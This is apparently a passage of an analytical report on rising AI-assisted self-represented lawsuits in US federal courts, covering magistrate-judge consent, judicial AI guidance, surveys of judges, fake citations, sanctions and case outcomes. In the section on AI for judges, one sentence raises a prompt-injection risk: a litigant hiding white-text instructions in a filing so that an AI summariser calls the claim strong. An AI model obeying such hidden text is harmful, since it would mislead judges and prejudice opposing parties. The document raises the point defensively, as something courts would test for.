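When a magistrate judge decides a whole case by consent under section 636(c), any appeal goes straight to the appeals court. But all the parties must consent, including any defendants who don't yet know about the lawsuit. That makes consent hardest to get at screening, when a hopeless case takes the least work to end. In 2017 the Seventh and Ninth Circuits both held that a magistrate judge could not dismiss a case at screening when only the plaintiff had consented. In those circuits, the warehouse worker could consent on the day she filed, but a district judge would still have to sign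 the order dismissing her complaint if it failed screening.

### Colorado's swap

The federal court in Colorado assigns some new civil cases directly to magistrate judges and sends the parties a consent form. If any party declines, the case moves to a district judge. Colorado Politics reported that magistrate judges there generally have 50 to 60 consent cases each. Magistrate Judge Michael Hegarty thought self-represented plaintiffs might consent more often when they believe they have a credible claim against the government.

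Consenting to a magistrate judge can get a civil case to trial sooner. District judges must give priority to criminal trials, so civil litigants in Colorado reached trial fastest before a magistrate judge and slowest before an active district judge, according to The Gazette (2024). District Judge Charlotte Sweeney estimated that she spends at least 500 hours a year on criminal matters. She told a legal event that a magistrate judge can give a civil case much more time, but some of her colleagues are less keen on the idea, The Gazette (2026) reported.

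Waiting for consent could slow down immigration habeas cases. Habeas Dockets' *District of Colorado • 1:25-cv-03969* (2026) records a case from March 2026 in which everyone agreed to a magistrate judge, but the order putting the agreement into effect came six days after the form. Habeas Dockets' *District of Colorado • 1:26-cv-02933* (2026) shows that in July the clerk assigned another petition to Varholak, then reassigned it to District Judge Gordon Gallagher because not all the parties consented. Gallagher granted part of the petition the same day it was reassigned, so the detainee lost little time, but Gallagher had to rule on a case he had only just received.

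The switch to district judges that Varholak described in December 2026 must have been recent, because the clerk was still assigning new ICE detention cases to magistrate judges on July 20, according to Habeas Dockets' *District of Colorado • 1:26-cv-03279* (2026). Cole (2026) reported in *ICE detention cases are surging in Colorado* that by then the district had been receiving more than 150 a month since March. In effect, the judges have swapped work, with magistrate judges absorbing much of the rise in pro se motions. This avoids the consent step in the cases where delay does the most harm, but it doesn't give the court more hours.

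Other courts have done the opposite. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *General Order 08-26* (2026), district and magistrate judges share the petitions as far as possible. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona has also widened its pool of judges and, since June 15, 2026, has let a detainee's lawyer consent to a magistrate judge when filing the case, according to its *Important Information Regarding New 2241 Habeas/463 Immigration Petitions* (2026). Asking for consent at filing removes some of the delay, although the government still has to agree.

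None of these courts needed permission from Congress, because under 28 U.S.C. 137 each district court divides its work by its own rules and orders. Most assign cases at random so that litigants can't choose their judge and nobody can suspect the court of choosing one to get a particular result.

A court could make a limited exception for repeat filers and give their new suits to the judge who knows the old ones. Alaska's federal court got much of this benefit when Judge Beistline screened Tamisha Lewis-Junge's 63 lawsuits together. Giving every pro se case to one judge would be much riskier, because a judge who was unusually quick to dismiss would hurt every self-represented plaintiff in the district.

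### Staff attorneys and borrowed judges

The staff attorneys who read pro se filings are in short supply too. The Judicial Conference allots pro se law clerks to courts under a formula from September 2017. Since 2024, a court with more of these clerks than the formula allows has not been able to replace one who leaves. In March 2026, the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) extended that freeze until a new formula takes effect, which it expects in FY2029 at the earliest, more than five years after the release of GPT-4. It also extended a protection that lets courts keep their existing clerks if filings fall.

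A court with a steep rise in filings may avoid the freeze, since its allowance appears to depend largely on how many cases it receives. But a formula from 2017 can't account for the extra reading created by the recent increase in docket entries per case.

Courts can also borrow judges. In the first half of 2025, 53 judges took on 90 assignments outside their own circuits, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States (2025). In the second half, 42 judges took on 60. Retired magistrate judges can return to work too, and in December 2025 a Conference committee approved requests from eight courts concerning 11 of them. These measures can help a court with a sudden vacancy, but they can't do much about 18,280 additional pro se cases a year.

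The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado also changed how it collects a $60 fee that lawyers pay every two years, to help fund its clinic for people without lawyers. Advice there could prevent a whole case, for instance if someone like Donald Sauve learned that a federal court can't reopen his divorce.

### What the guidance on AI allows

Shah and Levy write that Judicial Conference guidance from 2024 prohibits federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. They conclude that policy prevents judges from speeding up their work as litigants have. They seem to be wrong about both the date and the content of the guidance.

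The best public account is a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee from Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). He said that a task force of judges and court staff had written interim guidance, which went to all federal courts on July 31, 2025. He described the guidance as suggestions and wrote that it aims to allow "use of and experimentation with AI tools".

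The task force warned judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and recommended extreme caution when using it on novel legal questions. It said judges remain accountable for what the AI produces, should check all of it, and should consider whether to disclose that they used it. It also encouraged each court to define which tasks its approved tools may perform.

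A judge who has read the warehouse worker's complaint and decided to dismiss it could have AI draft the order, then check and sign it. But a judge who asked AI whether to dismiss the complaint would be doing what the task force warned against. In practice, the line between drafting and deciding can blur, because a fluent draft may persuade a judge who is not quite decided.

The courts declined to release the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), so the public has to rely on Conrad's summary. But Allison Goddard, the California magistrate judge, told the same outlet that she uses AI for first drafts of orders. She is unlikely to have volunteered this four months after the guidance came out if it banned the practice. The 2024 date may come from earlier warnings, as Conrad wrote that his office had been warning courts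 about the risks AI poses to judicial opinions since that year.

The July 2025 guidance was meant to be temporary, but the Conference's March 2026 report mentions no permanent replacement. One Conference committee was still considering whether to turn on generative AI features in the legal research services courts already use, while another discussed the long-term cost. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas, said in June 2026 that each of the 94 districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Some districts may therefore restrict drafting, but Shah and Levy's national ban does not appear to exist.

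### How many judges use it, and for what

The best figures come from a December 2025 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey went to a random sample of 502 judges from 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied. The respondents were 43 district judges, 32 magistrate judges, 31 bankruptcy judges and only six appeals judges.

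| How often judges use AI in their work | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

News reports usually give the share of judges who have used AI at all, just over 60%. Excluding those who use it rarely, the share is 42%. Law360 concluded from the survey that more than half of federal judges are at least experimenting with AI, which assumes that the 390 who didn't reply are similar to those who did. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. Even if they weren't, the small sample gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

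The judges preferred AI built into legal research services to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Legal research was their most common use (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). A third allow or encourage AI in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. Only about four in ten said court administrators had offered them any training.

Rodriguez, who co-wrote the survey, set up the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium in early 2026 to help fill that gap, along with Maritza Braswell, the Colorado magistrate judge, and Scott Schlegel, a state appeals judge in Louisiana. The Consortium offers training and a forum for questions, and about 350 judges had joined by June. Braswell told Axios, in *May (A)I approach the bench?*, that people tend to start from fear because the technology moves so quickly, and that the group wanted them to start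 from knowledge. The founders are enthusiasts, so the Consortium's growth shows that many judges are curious about AI but not that using it has saved them time.

Rodriguez has tried to measure how much time AI could save. After spending about ten months on a 130-page ruling, he gave public documents from the case to an AI tool and had it draft the findings of fact. He told Bloomberg Government that with AI he could have issued a checked ruling in two months. This is his own estimate for one case, and he already knew what the answer should be, which makes a draft much easier to check. A long ruling on evidence is also very different from the short orders that end most pro se cases.

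Other judges use AI for smaller jobs. Rodriguez has it turn the docket into a chronology before a case conference. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes judges using it for procedural histories, jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used it during a hearing to research a point.

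No federal court appears to have published a test of AI for sorting or summarising pro se filings, although that is where the courts most need help. A court could safely run one by having AI summarise a few hundred complaints from closed cases and comparing the results with what its staff attorneys found. The most important measure would be how many valid claims the AI missed, such as a plausible complaint about jail conditions among dozens of accusations about hypnosis.

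### Judge Neals's opinion

In June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion containing errors from generative AI. He later withdrew it. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, had a similar problem with an order that summer. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that the mistakes in the two cases included misidentified people and misquoted state law, and that neither draft had gone through the judge's usual review.

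Neals told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that a law student working as an intern had used AI. He banned his staff from using it for research or drafting. But he said the student's law school already prohibited AI in internships, so one ban had failed. A rule that nothing leaves chambers until someone has opened every cited case would catch invented quotations whether or not the intern admitted using AI.

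The episode is still a serious warning for pro se cases. Lawyers noticed the errors in Neals's case, but if a judge had dismissed the warehouse worker's complaint by citing a nonexistent quotation, the worker might never have checked it, and her employer's lawyers would have had little incentive to point it out. Schlegel told Axios that judges must be more careful than litigants, because when they sign an order, "if there's something wrong in it, that's the law".

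### More AI for judges

To help the courts keep up, Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, sending more simple cases to magistrate judges or special triage procedures, and perhaps creating a new lower court that works mostly with AI.

If Conrad's description of the guidance is accurate, judges can use AI without a change in national rules. Courts would still need money and secure tools, and Rodriguez told Law360 that they have been "woefully deficient" at vetting AI products for judges. Judges would also have to check AI output as they demand that litigants do. If a draft takes two minutes to produce and an hour to check, a judge with 500 cases will be tempted to skim it.

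A litigant could also hide an instruction in a filing, perhaps in white text, telling any AI that reads it to describe the claim as strong. Judges would need to test for this before relying on AI summaries.

Checking citations is probably the safest place to start. Software can check whether a case exists at the given volume and page, and whether a quotation appears in it, and neither task requires deciding who should win. It could spare judges most of the searching that Magistrate Judge Starnella did by hand in *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*. A staff attorney would still have to confirm each apparent fake before the judge accused anyone.

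### More cases for magistrate judges

Sending more cases to magistrate judges would add a manageable number to each judge's caseload. Jaitley and colleagues counted 612 active magistrate judges. If those judges took all the additional pro se cases of FY2025, each would get about 30 more a year.

The legal obstacle is that magistrate judges can decide whole civil cases only if the parties consent. Courts can encourage consent, as Sweeney does, but the parties must remain free to refuse. Congress probably couldn't abolish the requirement, because appeals courts upheld this power largely on the ground that the parties had agreed to its use. Without consent, a district judge has to make the final decision, and dealing with objections to the magistrate judge's recommendations could use up much of the time saved.

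The Judicial Conference can create magistrate judge positions without an act of Congress, as long as it has the money. In September 2025 it authorised three new full-time positions, in Tennessee, Idaho and Florida, and converted a part-time position in Pennsylvania to full-time. The new positions increase the number of magistrate judges by about half a percent.

Shah and Levy's definition of a simple case is a bigger problem for their proposal. They acknowledge that it is not a literal measure of legal complexity, since it is based on how often people went without a lawyer before AI. The warehouse worker's claim would count as simple even though it depends on what her supervisor knew and why he fired her. A court could sensibly set up a faster track for narrower groups of cases, such as suits plainly barred by a judge's immunity. But the study's "simple" category is too broad to use for deciding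 who gets a district judge.

Since 2021, the Judicial Conference has asked Congress to raise the minimum amount in dispute for lawsuits between citizens of different states from $75,000 to $150,000, which would push some cases into state courts. The change wouldn't affect the civil rights and employment cases, which come under federal law. A plaintiff who claimed $700,000 for a fall in a shop because a chatbot gave her that figure would also meet either threshold, at least until someone challenged the amount.

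### A court that works mostly with AI

Only Congress could create a new federal court, and the Constitution would limit what that court could do. Article III generally reserves final decisions in ordinary private disputes for judges with life tenure, unless the parties consent. The Seventh Amendment also gives a right to a jury in many claims for damages. An AI system could therefore write recommendations, or decide cases if both sides agreed to accept its answer, but Congress could not have it decide the warehouse worker's lawsuit without that agreement.

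The nearest existing model for an AI court is the Copyright Claims Board, which opened in 2022. Its three human officers decide copyright disputes of up to $30,000, and a defendant can opt out. An employer sued by a plaintiff without a lawyer would have good reason to opt out of an AI court if it expected her to struggle in an ordinary one.

Appeals would be a problem too. If people who lost could easily appeal to a human judge, many would, using a chatbot to write the papers. If they couldn't, AI would decide the cases of people too poor to hire a lawyer, while everyone else still got a judge. Shah and Levy offer the idea only as a more drastic step in case the existing lower courts are already too burdened. Nobody has yet shown that AI can reliably summarise these complaints, let alone decide them, so it makes sense to leave this idea until much later.

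### New judgeships

More district judges would avoid most of these difficulties, but Congress last expanded their number comprehensively in 1990. In December 2024 it passed a bill, with bipartisan Senate support, to add 66 district judgeships over about a decade. President Biden vetoed it. By then Donald Trump had won the election and would have filled the first group of seats. The Conference's committees were still discussing judgeship legislation in September 2025 and March 2026, and Shah and Levy did not expect an influx of judges.

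The judiciary's measure of its need for judges may also understate the problem. To decide how many judgeships to request, the Conference considers each court's weighted caseload, in which types of case that take judges longer count for more. The current weights date from March 2016, so the weighted caseload rises with the number of pro se cases but doesn't include any extra time that judges now spend on each one. The Conference can adjust the weights between full studies. In September 2025 it gave prisoners' motions for compassionate release an interim weight of 0.63, because judges had been getting no credit for that work. It could do the same for pro se cases if the Federal Judicial Center timed a sample of them.

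## What the measures have done to workloads and to litigants

Neither the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts nor any individual court appears to have published a before-and-after study of an AI rule, a fine or a filing limit. The work these measures save is harder to find than the work they add. Every show-cause order and corrected filing appears on a docket, but a litigant who checks her draft and removes a fake case leaves no record of it.

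### Whether the load has fallen

The best data on court activity end before many of the measures began. Shah and Levy could follow 180 days of docket entries only for cases filed up to June 2025. Judge Wang's AI certificate in Colorado and the revised rule in eastern Texas both took effect in December 2025, and the Tenth Circuit's rule takes effect in January 2027.

Later figures show no sign of a fall in filings. eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* repeats a count of 29,323 pro se cases "so far in 2026 (as of May)" but doesn't specify whether 2026 means the fiscal year, which began in October, or the calendar year. If it is the fiscal year and the count runs to the end of May, people were filing about 44,000 cases a year, slightly more than in FY2025. If it is the calendar year, the rate was much higher.

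National totals are too large to show the effect of one court's order. Colorado received less than 2% of the country's non-prisoner pro se cases in FY2025. If a rule there had prevented a fifth of those cases, the national total would have been only about 0.3% lower, in a year when it rose by almost a third. Most AI rules are meant to keep false citations out of filings, not to reduce the number of lawsuits, so a count of new cases can't show whether they work.

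Comparing neighbouring courts is a little more informative. Shah and Levy list each district's pro se filings in FY2025 alongside those in its busiest year before AI. Filings rose 69% in the Western District of North Carolina, whose order against AI in briefs is the closest thing to a court-wide ban. They rose 38% in the state's Middle District and 3% in the Eastern. The order doesn't seem to have stopped people from suing, perhaps because it covers briefs and people can still draft a complaint with a chatbot.

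The Texas figures weakly suggest the opposite. Filings rose less in the two districts with court-wide AI rules (55% in the Eastern and 52% in the Northern) than in the other two (70% in the Southern and 90% in the Western). This is consistent with the rules deterring some people from filing, but a comparison of so few courts, with different histories, can't establish that they did.

Researchers could run a much better test in Colorado. Wang's certificate applies only in her own cases, and courts usually assign cases to judges at random, so her colleagues' cases can serve as a comparison group. Researchers could check every citation in pro se briefs from her cases and theirs, for the year before her order and the year after. If invented citations fell further in her cases, the certificate would be the likely reason.

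### Whether fines reduce invented citations

Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is enough to deter the litigant, and others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. The ruling that fined Paul Kimmel $2,900, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes that limit. Judges are therefore supposed to choose a penalty by its deterrent effect, but nobody has measured that effect.

The raw counts are discouraging. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority, reports that by October 2026 one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. If the tracker is Damien Charlotin's, as its size suggests, the decline he described in November can only have begun late in the year. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 federal cases in the first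 quarter of 2026.

The rising count of fake citations doesn't prove that the courts' approach has failed, though some commentators draw that conclusion from it and may be right. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the mixture of disclosure orders, bans and uneven penalties has done little to stop fake citations, and calls for a nationwide rule. But many more people were using AI by 2026, and more judges were looking for its mistakes, so the count might have risen even faster without fines. Measuring deterrence would require the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a fake citation, before and after litigants learned of the penalties.

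Some evidence comes from individual courts, mostly about lawyers. The Southern District of Texas issued a standing order in May cautioning lawyers and pro se litigants to check AI output. In July, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of that court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. She wrote that her busy division had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The lawyer may have written the brief before the order was issued, so the episode is better evidence of the burden on the court than of the order's failure. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites an Indiana ruling from February 2025 as an example of judges raising penalties after lighter ones failed to deter the conduct.

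Fines have even less chance of deterring people without lawyers. About one in twenty of the recorded pro se cases led to a monetary penalty, and a first-time plaintiff is far less likely than a lawyer to read about someone else's fine. Cohen-Sasson found that most plaintiffs whose complaints show signs of AI use seem to be new to the courts. A warning sent to each new litigant at the start of the case would reach them in time, but news of a fine in another person's lawsuit probably would not.

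Better chatbots could reduce the problem without help from judges, but progress has been uneven. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, invented citations did not consistently become rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so newer models may well do better.

### How the cases end

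Shah and Levy sorted pro se cases that closed within 180 days into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Pro se side lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
| Pro se side won a judgment | under 1% | under 1% |

They expected easier filing to bring in weaker cases, because the lawsuits people had not previously thought worth filing should be weaker on average than the ones they had filed. The table gives little support for this. Dismissals rose by three percentage points, but so did settlements, and dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%.

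Losses may have fallen more because the mix of litigants changed than because litigants did better. Defendants without lawyers often lose by judgment, for instance when a bank forecloses. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 19% of all pro se cases before AI to 9% in FY2025. If the table includes these cases, as it seems to, their shrinking share could account for much of the drop in losses. Among the remaining outcomes, dismissals made up just under three quarters both before and after AI.

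### What a 180-day window leaves out

Because Shah and Levy used a fixed window, they could count only cases that closed within 180 days of filing. By mid-2025, a little over 4,000 of the pro se cases filed in a quarter closed that quickly, while the courts were receiving more than 10,000 a quarter. The table probably omits about half of the new cases or more.

Cases that get past screening are more likely to be in the omitted half, because a case that fails screening can easily end in time. Suppose the warehouse worker takes the full 90 days to serve her employer, which moves to dismiss three weeks later. After both sides have filed their briefs, the judge may have only a month or so to rule before the window closes. If the worker's case survives the motion, discovery will take months, and any settlement or trial will come too late to be counted.

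Such a window would miss Oscar Brownfield's case. He became known for the $500 fine over his fictitious citations, but Bloomberg Law reported in April 2026 that he was preparing for trial, which is further than most claims get. He claims that his Oklahoma school district illegally removed him as a substitute teacher and wrestling coach after he complained of discrimination against female athletes.

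Shah and Levy's longest window, a year, leaves out every case filed in 2025. The outcome of a typical contested case from that year won't be known until at least 2027.

### Whether complaints written with AI do worse

Cohen-Sasson's results look more pessimistic. He compared freely written complaints that showed signs of AI use with those from the same period that didn't, in civil rights and "other statutory" cases that had ended. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the cases with signs of AI use and 53.6% of the others. The cases with signs of AI use were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Law360 Pulse compared these findings with Shah and Levy's and called the result a surprising paradox, because AI seems to get more people into court without helping them succeed there.

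The two studies could both be right, because they compare different things. Shah and Levy compared all pro se cases before AI with all those since, and found that the dismissal rate rose three points. Cohen-Sasson compared marked complaints with the rest. Marked complaints are only 406 of the 2,317 in the outcome data, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only 1.3 points.

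Part of Cohen-Sasson's gap may also come from timing. He did not track every case for the same length of time, and signs of AI became more common through the period, so the marked complaints are newer on average. Suppose that in every quarter half the cases are dismissed after six months and the other half settle after eighteen. Dismissals would then make up half of the finished cases among those filed two years before the data end, but all of the finished cases among those filed one year before. The newer group would have a higher share of dismissals even though its cases will eventually end the same way. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending. Comparing marked and unmarked complaints filed in the same quarter, over the same number of days, would show how much of the gap remains.

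He offers several explanations for any gap that survives. A chatbot can easily supply legal authority, and the marked complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 in the others. But federal judges look for facts that make a claim plausible, which only the plaintiff can provide. People may also be filing weaker cases because drafting is easy, or because the chatbot agreed with them. To separate these explanations, someone would have to read a sample of the complaints and grade the underlying claims.

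We can learn almost nothing from the win rates. Law360 Pulse reported that plaintiffs won 6.4% of lawsuits filed using AI and 8.4% of the rest, counting only cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side. That is 3 wins in 47 cases and 28 in 333, so a couple more wins with AI would have reversed the order. These rates are much higher than Shah and Levy's "under 1%" because that figure is a share of all cases that ended quickly, including settlements and dismissals. The ABA Journal cited an older finding that pro se plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. That figure probably also leaves out settlements.

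### More settlements and more dismissals

The number of cases has doubled while the mix of outcomes has stayed stable, so the number of people who get something and the number who get nothing have both risen. Before AI, about 390 pro se cases a quarter settled within 180 days. By mid-2025, more than 900 did, and dismissals by judges had risen from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500. At that pace, there would be roughly 2,000 more settlements and 5,200 more dismissals a year than before AI. Outright wins are so rare that even if they doubled, there would be fewer than about 40 a quarter.

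One person can account for dozens of dismissals, so these case counts don't show how many people were involved. It is also unclear whether AI caused the extra cases. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody had shown that AI was producing lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed. He pointed to rising consumer debt and defaults as another possible cause.

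The value of the extra settlements is also unclear, because the court data don't record what anyone received. Some employers may have paid because the claim was sound, and others because fighting it would have cost more than settling. Lawyers for employers told Bloomberg Law that the volume of AI-assisted filings and document requests lengthens cases and raises their settlement value. Workers still recover money when an employer settles to avoid legal costs, but such a settlement is little evidence that the courts are correcting more wrongs.

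About 64% of pro se plaintiffs since ChatGPT's release did not have a fee waiver, so most people whose cases judges dismiss have also paid the $405 filing fee. Cohen-Sasson argues that taking part can still have value for them, since someone who files and loses has at least been heard. That seems more plausible for a plaintiff who receives a reasoned ruling than for one whose chatbot had assured her she would win.

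### Individual results

Amr Abouelmagd and his ex-wife, both without lawyers, fought a cross-border custody case from federal court in Brooklyn to the Supreme Court. He relied on friends, court clerks and ChatGPT, which helped him write his many motions. In December 2025 Justice Sonia Sotomayor issued an order in his favor, which Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes as indirectly validating his use of ChatGPT.

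That reads a lot into the order, which looked like a justice's routine denial of a long-shot emergency motion. Such denials normally don't endorse either side's reasoning. His opponent had no lawyer either, so the case can't show how an AI-assisted litigant would fare against one, but it does show that a layperson with a chatbot can keep a difficult case going through several courts and come out ahead.

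Bloomberg Law also lists a $27.5 million verdict in a retaliation suit against Dignity Health among cases that "some plaintiffs or small firms" have used AI to win. A law firm with AI is in a very different position from the warehouse worker, so the verdict shouldn't count as a pro se success unless it is clear that the plaintiff, not a firm, did the work.

Minjie Zheng lost his case and owes $66,129. Ifeoma Obi lost hers and was then fined $5,000. Donald Sauve received two dismissals, and a judge ordered his papers shredded. Joshua Levy, who co-wrote the main study, told Law360 Pulse that it is "still very, very, very rare" for a pro se litigant to win.

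Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge in Brooklyn who also found invented cases in a persuasive brief, told an American Bar Association conference that her court had received "better pleadings" and some more informed responses to motions to dismiss. This is compatible with flat outcome figures, because a judge who understands a clear response sooner may also reject it sooner. Better papers should help most when a judge would otherwise have missed a sound claim in a confusing filing, and there may be too few of those claims to change a national percentage.

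### What else people without money can use

"How come these people don't have another way, other than using AI?" Sateesh Nori, a legal aid lawyer in New York, said to the New York Times, as The Decoder reported. Under a 2017 law, low-income tenants facing eviction in New York are entitled to a free lawyer, yet up to half of them still come to court without one. Those are state cases, but federal plaintiffs have no such guarantee, so they can expect even less help.

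A 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated that low-income Americans got no legal help or not enough for 92% of their civil legal problems. The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot?* cites that estimate alongside the case of Nicole Silverberg of Las Vegas. She wanted to sue her former landlord in federal court, alleging that he had evicted her for complaining about contaminated water. She couldn't find a lawyer who would work for a share of the proceeds, and she couldn't afford to pay one in advance, so she paid for ChatGPT and Grok.

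The share of pro se plaintiffs with fee waivers has fallen, so the poorest litigants have not driven the rise, but their number has still grown. Applying Cohen-Sasson's percentages to his quarterly averages gives about 1,760 plaintiffs with fee waivers a quarter before ChatGPT and 2,300 since, an increase of roughly 30%. Without a chatbot, many of them would realistically have had only a blank form to work from or would not have sued at all. Defence lawyers tend to compare these plaintiffs' results with those of people who had lawyers, which is therefore the wrong standard.

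Bloomberg Law reports that law schools including Cornell and Stanford use AI tools to teach low-income people about their rights and how to handle a case. Shah and Levy cite experimental evidence that help from lawyers improves results for those who get it. Researchers could run a similar experiment by offering a tested legal chatbot to a random half of visitors to a court's self-help clinic, then comparing how many filed, how many decided not to, and what happened to each group.

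### Whether the measures put off valid claims

Some legal scholars worry that judges' AI orders discourage people from using the technology and create new barriers for those without lawyers, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. The concern is reasonable, since the threat of penalties is likely to deter careful people more than reckless ones. But no data support it yet, and the growth in lawsuits in western North Carolina suggests that even a strict order does not necessarily reduce their number.

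Litigants can also face threats from opposing lawyers. Nan Zhong, who is suing universities over their admissions, said the lawyers on the other side tried to "bully" him by warning that he might have to pay their fees. He used AI to work out a reply, with what he called great success. A plaintiff who had stopped using her chatbot because of a judge's warning would have faced the same threat alone, and might have dropped a good case.

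Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that federal judges in the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium would rather courts adapt how they manage cases than restrict these litigants' access. Cohen-Sasson takes a similar view, partly because a ban on AI would be hard to enforce.

People who never file do not appear in court records, so researchers would have to find them by surveying visitors to legal clinics or self-help centres. People who give up after filing are easier to find. Researchers could collect every pro se case in which a judge issued a show-cause order over fake citations, count the plaintiffs who stopped responding, and have lawyers check those plaintiffs' complaints for claims worth pursuing. Brownfield would not count as having given up, since he kept preparing for trial after his fine.
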